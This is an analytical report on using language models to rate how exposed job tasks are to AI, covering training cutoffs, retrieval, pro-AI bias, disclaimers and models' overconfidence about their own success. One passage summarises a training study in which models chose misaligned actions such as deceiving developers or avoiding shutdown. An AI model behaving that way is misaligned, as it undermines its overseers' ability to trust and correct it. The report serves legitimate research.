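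Eloundou and colleagues could not assume that GPT-4's training text described what GPT-4 could do, so their rubric had to describe it. The rubric named OpenAI's most powerful model, stated its limits, and listed kinds of work that count as directly exposed, such as translating text and summarizing documents. GPT-4's ratings therefore partly reflect what four researchers who had seen the model already believed about it. For tasks unlike those on the list, GPT-4 had to infer how well "the most powerful" model would do.

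### How quickly the picture goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), came out in March, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from the ARC Prize organization that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

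*Beyond Passing Tests* lists training cutoffs as late as June 2026. A model with that cutoff could have trained on the news that frontier models fail almost all of ARC-AGI-3, but not on the news that one of them now passes most of it. The first benchmark in the series lasted much longer, from 2019 to 2024, so a model's information about it could be years old and still roughly right. The jump from under 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a true statement about AI's limits can become false within eight months, but it can't be converted into a number of exposed jobs because puzzle environments aren't job tasks.

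A rater could allow for this, because its training text also shows that AI has improved quickly. It might adjust its ratings upward, perhaps by too much. The cutoff is therefore a reason to expect understatement, but it doesn't show that understatement happens.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether models underrate current AI by asking a model how well the best systems do on benchmarks published after its cutoff, then comparing its answers with the real scores. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the models that rate exposure. The nearest evidence suggests the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models are overconfident about which tasks they can solve. But that finding is about models' confidence in their own answers, and a model could overrate its own chances on a task while still underrating the best current systems.

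On average, GPT-4's exposure ratings were about as high as the human ratings or higher, even though the human raters knew of newer models than GPT-4's training text described. But this isn't good evidence against understatement, because the researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its ratings closer to their own labels.

### When raters learn what people use AI for

Newer raters may err differently, by reporting what people do with AI instead of what AI could do, because their training text contains a great deal about how people use chatbots. For example, a rater that had learned from usage records might give a lower exposure rating to drug refills, which Anthropic judged fully exposed although it had observed no such use.

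Henseke and colleagues could test for this because the nine models they used as raters were released between 2024 and 2026. They first checked whether later models gave higher scores overall. Mean exposure fell across Google's models, from 0.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest of all nine. Across OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then fell back to 0.35.

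These averages also count against the simple explanation that later training cutoffs lead to higher scores. Each new Gemini model could learn about stronger systems than the previous model could, yet it gave lower scores.

An average can fall while some tasks rise, so the main test looked for movement toward particular tasks. For two models from the same company, it asks whether observed use helps to predict the later model's rating once the earlier model's rating of the same task is held fixed. In outline:

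later rating = *a* + *b* × earlier rating + *c* × observed use + remainder

If *c* is positive, the later model rates tasks for which people use AI heavily higher than the earlier rating predicts. This could happen without feedback, because both ratings are imperfect measures of the same exposure and people tend to use AI where it works, so use would probably help to predict either rating from the other. Henseke and colleagues therefore also ran the test with the two models swapped and compared the results. An older model can't have learned from use that came after it, so the reversed test shows how large *c* can get without any feedback.

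They applied this to six pairs of models, with two measures of AI use. One was workers' reports of their AI use, compared within occupations. The average drift toward use was −0.003 of an interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and none of the six pairs showed significant drift. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because workers report their AI use with some error and ratings from adjacent generations of models correlate at about 0.9, which leaves little variation for use to explain.

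The other measure was each task's share of conversations with Claude. Anthropic had published 630 clusters of similar conversations, and Henseke and colleagues matched them to their 44 work activities. Only one of the six pairs of models showed significant drift on this measure. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ratings rose by 0.170 of an interquartile range for each interquartile range increase in conversation share. The result remained significant after a correction for the twelve comparisons in the study (*p* = 0.039).

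The study can't identify why Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings moved toward the tasks people bring to a chatbot. The model may have learned from text about AI use, or it may assess the work more accurately. Greater accuracy would produce the same shift, because people mostly bring chatbots tasks that chatbots do well. The drop in average exposure from 0.40 to 0.29 fits both explanations. People use AI for only part of what it can do, so a rater that reported use would give low scores. An accurate rater would also give lower scores than Gemini 1.5 Pro if that model's scores had been too high.

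To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that AI does well but that people rarely give it. If newer raters give those tasks lower ratings, the ratings reflect how often people use AI for them rather than how well it does them.

### Describing the system in the prompt

Researchers can compensate for a rater's outdated knowledge by describing in the prompt what the target system can do, as Dominski and Lee did for their five stages of AI. They then asked the model to reason step by step about how much of the task AI could perform, and to give a percentage from 0 to 100 and a confidence level of high, moderate or low. Anyone who disagrees with a description can change it and run the prompt again.

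A rater can't learn from a list of abilities how well a system performs them in practice. The training text of Dominski and Lee's two raters, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended in October 2023 and April 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. When the raters scored customer service above 80% for reasoning models, they had to infer from a description what such a system should be able to do. Dominski and Lee report similar scores from both models, but the models shared the description and had much the same gap in their training text, so their agreement adds little evidence that the scores are accurate.

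Dominski and Lee relate changes in exposure to changes in employment between late 2022 and early 2025, so any AI progress that the raters merely inferred counts as real in their economic results.

A longer description of the system leaves the model less to infer. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the November follow-up to their position paper, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked seven open models to rate a system that can plan, browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email through the worker's own accounts. Their rubric also names work that such a system speeds up enough to count as directly exposed, including drafting project briefs and outlining negotiation strategies. It lists automatic checks of prescriptions against a drug database as work that needs extra software.

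A rubric that detailed already contains part of the answer. If the three researchers are wrong about negotiation strategies, every rater that follows the rubric will be wrong too, and the raters will agree with one another. The prompt has replaced the rater's outdated knowledge with the researchers' judgment. This is probably an improvement, because readers can inspect a rubric but not what a model absorbed in training. However, someone still has to check the rubric's description against tests of the system.

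Even with a long rubric, the raters can still differ considerably. When the prompt included the same description and recent articles, the seven models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369.

### Giving the rater recent articles

The other remedy is to put recent articles in the rater's prompt. For a position paper of May 2026, Mouchel and colleagues collected nearly 35,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, along with about 19,000 research abstracts. They had three open models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. For each pair, one program searched for passages about that kind of work, a second reordered them by relevance, and up to six went into the prompt. The prompt also included survey data on working conditions in the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face, and an instruction to split the task into subtasks before choosing a label.

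This approach has an advantage over waiting for a newer rater because the age of the evidence no longer depends on the rater's training cutoff. Researchers can keep the same models, add new articles and rate the tasks again. Apart from random variation, any change in the scores then comes from the articles. This addresses one part of the circularity charge, that the instrument changes whenever the technology does.

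The paper's main result is that judges preferred the label based on retrieved text in over 72% of the cases where it differed from the label given without it. The judges were two language models and five people, all authors or members of the research group. The people looked at 200 cases and saw only the two labels. Their majority chose the label based on retrieved text 70.1% of the time, the other label 24.3% of the time and neither in the rest. Excluding the "neither" cases raises the first share to 74%.

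These preferences don't establish which labels are correct, because nobody timed workers to check them. A judge who thinks AI is overrated will tend to pick the more cautious label whether or not it is right. The five people also agreed with one another only moderately. In the follow-up, Mouchel and colleagues made similar comparisons between their labels and earlier ones. They did not count the results as evidence, because they had selected cases in which their own label had a visible advantage and the judging models used the same rubric as the raters.

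In a more informative experiment from the follow-up, the seven models rated every task twice under the same 2026 rubric, once with the added context and once without it.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Mean task score | 0.465 | 0.311 |
| US workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 | 69.0 million | 39.0 million |
| AUROC, tasks with observed Claude use against tasks without | 0.813 | 0.797 |
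| AUROC, non-physical against physical tasks | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| Correlation with Claude use across occupations | 0.602 | 0.662 |

The context lowered the average score by a third and moved 30 million workers below the line. It did not make the models better at ranking tasks. The small drop in the third row could be due to chance, but the drop in the fourth is statistically significant. However, the scores for whole occupations moved closer to the pattern of Claude use.

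If the raters had scored tasks too low because they lacked news of recent progress, as the cutoff argument holds, adding that news should have raised the average, but the average fell. The raters may have been scoring too high before, or something else in the added context may have pushed the scores down. The instructions tell the rater to let the most time-consuming subtask decide the label, and they present the survey data as a way to spot obstacles to replacing the worker. Either could lower scores even without the retrieved articles. Mouchel and colleagues added everything at once, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of retrieval. They say that adding one part at a time would isolate it.

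They also suspect their raters may be too cautious, because the models have 14 to 32 billion parameters and are rating much larger systems. But without the context, the same models gave an average rating of 0.465, compared with 0.348 for GPT-4's original ratings, so their small size did not make them give low ratings in general.

Even with the context, six of the seven models labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did, and direct exposure is the rating that depends most on the AI system's abilities. If only direct exposure counts, the new ratings put 13.9 million US workers in jobs with exposure above 0.5, compared with 5.5 million under GPT-4's ratings. The increase doesn't measure progress in AI, because the raters, the rubric and the prompt also changed, though one would expect an increase if AI had improved and the raters had been told so.

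The position paper treated the lower scores as a correction because they were closer to how much people use Claude. This is the weakest step in its argument, because people use Claude for only some of what it can do. True exposure should therefore be higher than observed use, and a score that drops closer to use may be less accurate. The follow-up accepts this and calls use on one platform a lower bound on exposure.

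Retrieval is also limited by gaps in its sources. Yahoo and Forbes supplied 57% of the news articles in the position paper. Only about 60% of occupations had retrieved text for at least one task, and coverage was thinnest in fields such as production and construction. In the follow-up, the search returned at least one passage for 99.6% of the pairs, but the passages were not always useful. For a neuropsychologist's task of counseling families, it returned passages about career counseling, which the rater set aside as irrelevant.

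A more basic problem is that news coverage tends to follow what companies have already done with AI. The follow-up's final index, which also adjusts the ratings to match Claude use, moved over 3,000 pairs from "exposed with added software" to "unexposed." Mouchel and colleagues describe these as tasks, such as inspecting a building site or negotiating in person, for which their evidence records no deployed system. "Unexposed" may well be the right rating for inspecting a building site. But if a model rates a task as unexposed because no news coverage describes AI doing it, the rating measures adoption instead of capability. Henseke and colleagues looked for that error in what models learn during training, and here it can enter through the prompt.

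The research abstracts could also make the ratings circular. The search returned only papers that mention both a technology and the labor market, and one of its queries included the phrase "occupational exposure." The abstracts given to the raters may therefore include the conclusions of earlier exposure studies, including some that rest on GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

Retrieval can bring a rater's information up to date, but it replaces the slant of the training text with the slant of the retrieved text. Researchers could measure how much that slant matters by running the same raters on different collections, for example by replacing business news with reports of AI systems tested on real work. If the scores changed a great deal, they would depend mostly on who had written the retrieved text. Mouchel and colleagues expected news and research to dwell on what AI might do, and they added the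 survey data on working conditions partly to counter that optimism.

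## Enthusiasm and caution about AI in the training data

Anyone can read the articles that Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters and judge whether they oversell AI, but a commercial model's training text is far larger and mostly secret. It includes years of press releases, forecasts, product reviews and complaints about AI. Yin and colleagues warn, according to Equitable Growth, that any bias in a model carries over into its exposure scores, and hype in the training text is an obvious possible source of bias.

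Hype can inflate exposure scores only if the training text overstates what AI can do, the model absorbs the overstatement, and the overstatement still affects the model's ratings under a rubric whose only criterion is whether a tool would halve the time a task takes. Good evidence shows that models absorb what people write about AI, but it concerns AI's behavior rather than its abilities. There is little evidence for the other two conditions.

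It is unclear whether the training text overstates AI's abilities on balance. Finding out would require sampling claims about AI from a training collection and checking each against what systems could do at the time. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI in public deliberation, describes errors in both directions. Some writers exaggerate what new tools can do, while others dwell on the limits of current systems or on trick questions that make them fail. The paper cites a 2018 claim that machine translation had matched human translators, which rested on a flawed experiment but looked much more reasonable by 2025. An exaggerated claim from 2018 may therefore fairly describe the system a model rates years later.

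### Models absorb what people write about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) provides the best evidence of absorption. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action in each scenario was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

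| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A small amount of text about AI can greatly change how a model answers questions about what an AI would do. Part of the effect remained after chat training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

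Surprisingly, though, after chat training the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior behaved better than the ordinary one. A slant in the training text can therefore be reversed in the finished model, so counting enthusiastic articles is not enough to infer a rater's bias. The experiment also tested conduct rather than beliefs about capability. A model might learn from stories that AI systems deceive people without overestimating how fast they process drug refills.

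### Better pay for the same job with an AI title

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used three experiments to test 11 finished models for a slant in favor of AI. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The first test used 100 open-ended prompts that asked for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first, with an average rank of 1.23 when it was included. Nearly every list about study or startups included it, but only 41% of those about investment did. These figures don't show a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. The prompts also asked what was best or most promising "right now", which invites fashionable answers.

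In the salary experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues checked the models' answers against US government records of applications to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. They paired 1,002 jobs that had AI-related titles with 1,002 that did not, matching each pair on year, occupation code, state, industry and official wage level. Each model estimated a job's salary from its title, occupation, location and industry. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models showed a gap, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

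The matching accounts for AI jobs clustering in expensive places and well-paid occupations, but two jobs with the same codes could still differ in other ways, so the researchers added a title swap. For 495 pairs, the models estimated each job's salary twice, once under its own title and once under its partner's, with every other detail unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7% more than their partners. Dividing 1.102 by 1.027 gives about 1.073, so the models added roughly 7% beyond the premium in the data.

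The swap shows that the title caused the higher estimate. Whether the estimate is *too* high depends on the benchmark, which is the prevailing wage (the typical pay for an occupation in an area at a given level of skill) and not the salary the employer offered. If AI specialists earn more than colleagues with the same occupation code, the prevailing wage would mostly not reflect the difference, and a model that estimated actual salaries correctly would look biased. Some of the 7% may therefore be a real premium. The swap also replaced the whole title and not just the word "AI", and titles can carry other information about a job.

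The last experiment avoids the wage problem by using degree counts. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates a college program awarded in a given year, for 304 yearly records of AI programs and 304 of other computing programs at similar colleges. They had the previous year's number where there was one. Relative to the true counts, the estimates for AI programs were 28% higher than those for the other programs.

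That figure makes the difference sound larger than it is, because about a third of the records had a true count of zero and the researchers added one to every prediction and every true count before dividing. For a program with no graduates, guessing eight instead of six raises the result from 7 to 9, a 29% difference. Among programs with a record from the year before, the excess was 15% and only just statistically significant. Still, the excess was positive for all 11 models in the full sample. It also remained when the comparison was with computer science alone, which a general enthusiasm for technology would not explain.

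### From a salary to a task rating

Trabelsi and colleagues make a good case that current models favor AI as a field, but they don't show that this preference comes from training text. They suggest hype as one possible cause, along with instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant and training that rewards agreeable answers.

A high salary estimate also doesn't imply that a model would rate AI's capabilities highly. The salary experiment concerns workers who build AI, while exposure ratings concern workers who use it as a tool. A model could overestimate the pay of machine learning engineers and still correctly estimate how much time a chatbot saves a pharmacist. One could even argue that engineers earn high salaries because AI systems don't work well without them.

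A salary estimate can drift up by any amount, but the Eloundou rubric counts a task as exposed only if the tool saves at least half the time. Suppose a rater's estimates of time saved are all 10% too high. A task with a true saving of 30% would be rated at 33% and stay unexposed, while a task with a true saving of 47% would be rated at 51.7% and count as exposed. Only tasks with a true saving between about 45.5% and 50% would change category, and nobody knows how many there are.

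The slant probably also varies across kinds of work. For creative writing, the known bias is against AI. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 13 models compare a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, with one by GPT-4 and choose which better matched a literary style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with the labels reversed. The gap between the two labeled conditions was 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for human readers. It persisted when the label described the author as an award-winning AI.

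Judging a finished passage is different from rating a task, but if both biases also affected exposure ratings, they would raise the ratings for technical work and lower them for creative work. That would change which jobs look most exposed, even if the ratings were averaged across several models.

### Trained modesty

Chat training could pull ratings down in another way, because developers train assistants on example conversations, many of which contain disclaimers. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted how often such disclaimers occur at each stage of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before chatbot transcripts were common. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer web collection and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations used to train the open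 model OLMo 2.

The phrase "I don't have access" is more relevant to work tasks, and it is about seven times as common in those conversations as in the newer web text. A model trained on this phrase might tend to rate any task involving somebody's files as needing extra software. This is a guess, since Šekrst studied very small models and mostly asked them whether they were conscious.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how often models make such disclaimers. Across eight pairs of models, the versions without chat training denied or played down their inner experience or abilities in 12% of answers to questions about themselves, while the chat-trained versions did so in 53%. Removing the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak lowered the chat-trained models' rate to 36%. The measure counts "I don't have feelings" and "I can't do that" together, so it doesn't show how often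 models disclaim an ability.

Models' habit of adding disclaimers about themselves probably does not affect most exposure ratings. When Maczan asked ordinary factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, the models hardly mentioned themselves. In Šekrst's tests, OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 92% of answers just after being told that it had no inner life, but in only 2.4% when asked what had produced a quoted sentence. The disclaimers depend heavily on whether the question is about the model itself. The Eloundou rubric concerns a worker with access to a language model, which is closer to the question about engines. The Milan team's method, in which models assess their own ability, seems more likely to trigger disclaimers.

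Researchers could test this easily by asking a model to rate the same tasks on both "could you do this?" and "could a worker with a language model do this faster?" Maczan also found a pattern of internal activity in three models that raises the rate of disclaimers when added and lowers it when subtracted. If subtracting it also raised exposure ratings, that would be fairly direct evidence that training makes models modest about their abilities. The test would need controls, because in one of the three models a random change of the same size also cut disclaimers sharply.

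The idea that chat training lowers exposure ratings is a conjecture until someone runs such a test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* finds that models are overconfident about which tasks they can solve. This counts against a strong version of the conjecture, because models can evidently produce disclaimers and still predict that they will succeed.

### When published scores become training data

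Newer training text probably also includes the published exposure scores, and a rater could repeat them without assessing the task. A 2026 model that repeated the Eloundou scores would probably underrate current AI.

A survey of models on a different question suggests what such repetition might look like. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgments and may echo published polls.

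Newer models agreed with one another even more closely. They may rate AI's capabilities more accurately, or they may share more training text, but the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

So far, models seem unlikely to have copied their exposure ratings wholesale from published ones. GPT-4 could not have repeated the 2023 scores, since its training text mostly ended in 2021, though it could have drawn on older work such as Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of automation risk. The three models that Yin and colleagues tested all came out after the scores were public, but if they had memorized GPT-4's labels, they would have agreed with one another, and their average scores differed 3.6-fold. Some 19,000 labels in a data file are also much harder to memorize than a single number that journalists quote constantly.

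It is harder to rule out that a model is repeating general verdicts about occupations. It might have learned from its training data that accountants are "highly exposed" and rated each of their tasks higher as a result. Henseke and colleagues prevented the copying of individual task labels by using activities from British surveys, for which GPT-4's original labels don't exist, but general verdicts could still have influenced their raters. Researchers could test for memory by rewording O\*NET tasks without changing their meaning. If a model's ratings matched the published labels better for the original wording, the model would probably be relying on text it had seen. A stronger test, which Kauk suggests for extinction estimates and which would also work for exposure scores, is to withhold the published figures from training and see whether the answers change.

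### Rating the same tool under another name

To isolate the effect of hype, a researcher could have a model rate the same tasks with the same rubric and list of abilities, but call the tool "an AI system" in one prompt, "a language model" in another and "a software program" in a third. If "an AI system" got higher ratings than "a software program", the difference would be due to the name alone. Comparing the difference across kinds of work would also show whether the slant changes their ranking.

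It is hard to describe the tool without revealing what it is. A program that drafts letters and summarizes documents on request is recognizably a language model whatever the prompt calls it, so a rater might apply the same slant under both names and show no difference. Describing the tool by its results would help, for example by stating that it handled 90 of 100 refill requests correctly in a third of the usual time, but that nearly gives away the rating and leaves little room for a slant to show. A compromise would be to give results on some tasks and ask for ratings of others. Even a clear difference would not establish which name produced the more accurate rating.

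No published study seems to have done this with work tasks and an exposure rubric. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) came closest in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, which measured trust. In mid-2024 they had eight models rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a gift. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm "an LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an expert algorithm narrowed it.

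So the label that should have benefited most from hype about language models was trusted least. However, the tool changed along with the name, so the result doesn't quite isolate the effect of the name. For example, someone choosing a system to fly a plane has good reason to trust a specialized algorithm over a language model.

Bo and colleagues then showed the same models, in each prompt, ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models now favored the algorithm, often even when it was the worse predictor. This matters for exposure ratings because a more detailed prompt may do something other than weaken a model's slant; here, the added detail coincided with a slant in the opposite direction.

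When the researchers repeated the study in January 2026 with six newer models, the average gap in trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor. A correction for hype based on 2024 models could therefore have made the ratings of 2026 models worse.

Changing the name in a prompt also can't show where a slant came from. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment by Tice and colleagues with text about what AI can do. They would add glowing reports to one model's training data and accounts of failure to another's, then have both models rate the same tasks. Each of the original models took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so most research groups would have to start by changing names in prompts.

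## How well models predict their own success before they try

Hype, trained disclaimers and outdated training text would bias a model's ratings less if the model could use knowledge of its own abilities to correct for them. Researchers can test for that knowledge much more directly than they can test exposure ratings, by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then giving it the task and grading the result.

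It matters whether a model estimates its chance of success before or after answering, because beforehand it has only the question and no answer to check for mistakes. Exposure ratings are closer to forecasts, since the rater never does the task. The rater also has less information than most forecasters. For example, it sees a line about authorizing drug refills rather than an actual refill request.

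*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two estimates a model can make of its own accuracy. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly before any answer has been proposed. The true value of P(IK) is the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, so a model that answers a question correctly in 15 of 20 attempts should have a P(IK) of 0.75 for that question.

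Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. They obtained P(IK) by training an extra output on questions where they already knew how often the model succeeded, rather than by asking the model in words. After training on trivia alone, this output partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on these new kinds of question were poorly calibrated. A model that rates O\*NET tasks has probably had no training of this sort, and most of the tasks would be new to it in the same sense.

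Tests of how well models judge their finished answers can't replace tests of how well they predict success beforehand. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) both found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. One likely reason is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues observed. Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence in three models from 2024 by asking for the confidence and the answer in separate prompts.

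### 1,140 programming tasks

The most thorough tests of models' forecasts of their own success are in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, which Barkan, Black and Sourbut released in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers told the model not to solve each problem, but to read it and estimate, as a percentage, its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very costly mistake. Separately, they had the model write the code and recorded whether it was correct.

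Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they went on to solve.

Newer and more capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success. The Claude models were the exception. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable of them, and discrimination seemed to improve, though most still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. A stronger rater than GPT-4 would therefore not necessarily predict its own success better.

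Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment. Otherwise, a reasoning model could have solved the problem before estimating its chances, and its forecast would have been a check of a finished answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about a rater that reasons at length, which might draft a sample letter or spreadsheet before deciding whether a language model could produce it.

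### Nine contracts at a dollar each

A model's stated chance of success might have no bearing on what it does, so the second experiment attached payoffs to its decisions. The model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code lost $1, and declining earned nothing. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

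Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, which made exactly half the contracts solvable. If a model accepts a share *h* of the solvable contracts and a share *f* of the unsolvable ones, then

average profit per contract = $0.50 × (*h* − *f*)

| Behavior | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Average profit |
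|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Chooses fairly well | 70% | 30% | $0.20 |
| Chooses perfectly | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

A model that ranks tasks well can still make no money if it overestimates its chances. The generous rater from the earlier ten-task example gave a 90% chance to every task it completed and 70% to every task it failed. If it accepted every contract it rated above 50%, it would accept them all and make no money. With a cutoff of 80%, it would accept only the tasks it could complete and make the maximum.

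Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, which is the right number, and its profits rose. But it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete, and its stated chances of success fell only a little. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, even though half the contracts were impossible for it.

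The three researchers describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their inflated estimates. Two findings support this. The models accepted nearly all contracts above some cutoff and declined nearly all below it, so the stated percentages did predict behavior. The researchers then asked what preferences would justify each cutoff. At a cutoff of *p*, a rational agent with wealth *w* is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

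*p* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

where *u* is the value the agent places on its total winnings. The left side is the expected benefit of winning a dollar, and the right side is the expected harm of losing one. With a cutoff of 50%, a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. With a cutoff of 80%, it matters four times as much. All the models came out as averse to risk.

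The second finding is weaker than the first. Any cutoff between 0 and 100% gives a *u* that rises with wealth, so models with consistent cutoffs could hardly have failed this test of rationality. The apparent risk aversion could also come from models discounting their own forecasts. A model that had seen its 80% forecasts come true only half the time might start to accept only when its forecast was at least 80%, and its decisions would look the same as if they came from an aversion to losses. If that is what happened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices reflected its abilities better than its stated percentages did.

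Labeling a task's exposure also requires a model to decide whether the task meets a threshold. An overconfident model with a high threshold could still label few tasks "exposed". This is one reason not to treat the overconfidence found here as a direct measure of how inflated exposure ratings are.

### Estimates along the way

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on longer tasks. They used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires fixing a reported problem in a real software project. Models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, each a single action such as opening a file or running a test. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

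Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned more about the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first tool call.

Early on, the Sonnet models quickly became more confident about the tasks they would solve, which improved discrimination. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail then slowly caught up, until discrimination was worse than at the start. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others in this experiment.

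This result means that researchers can't reliably fix a poor forecast in an exposure rating by having the model begin the task and then estimate again. For several models, the later estimate would have been more inflated than the first. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also found that estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards.

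### The same confidence at very different levels of skill

The evidence suggests that models state similarly high confidence whatever their accuracy. Averaging several raters therefore probably wouldn't cancel much of the error, though it would if some models were too confident and others not confident enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated 10,000 reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and had five models answer and then state their confidence. The models overestimated their accuracy by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points.

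Those estimates came after the answer. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected forecasts from three newer models before they tried the tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer to do things like set up a server or repair code. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, then tried the task 32 times. The table shows results from the easier of the paper's two benchmarks, which has 100 tasks, below those of the five older models. The average forecasts are the measured success rates plus the overconfidence the paper reports.

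| Model | When it gave the estimate | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | After answering | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | After answering | 94% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After answering | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | After answering | 94% | 63% |
| o1 | After answering | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before trying | 80% | 42% |
| Tmax-9B | Before trying | 77% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | Before trying | 86% | 73% |

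GPT-3.5 was right half as often as o1 but almost exactly as confident. In the October 2026 forecasts, the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was more confident on average than Tmax-9B, which succeeded more often. On one task involving a server with login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

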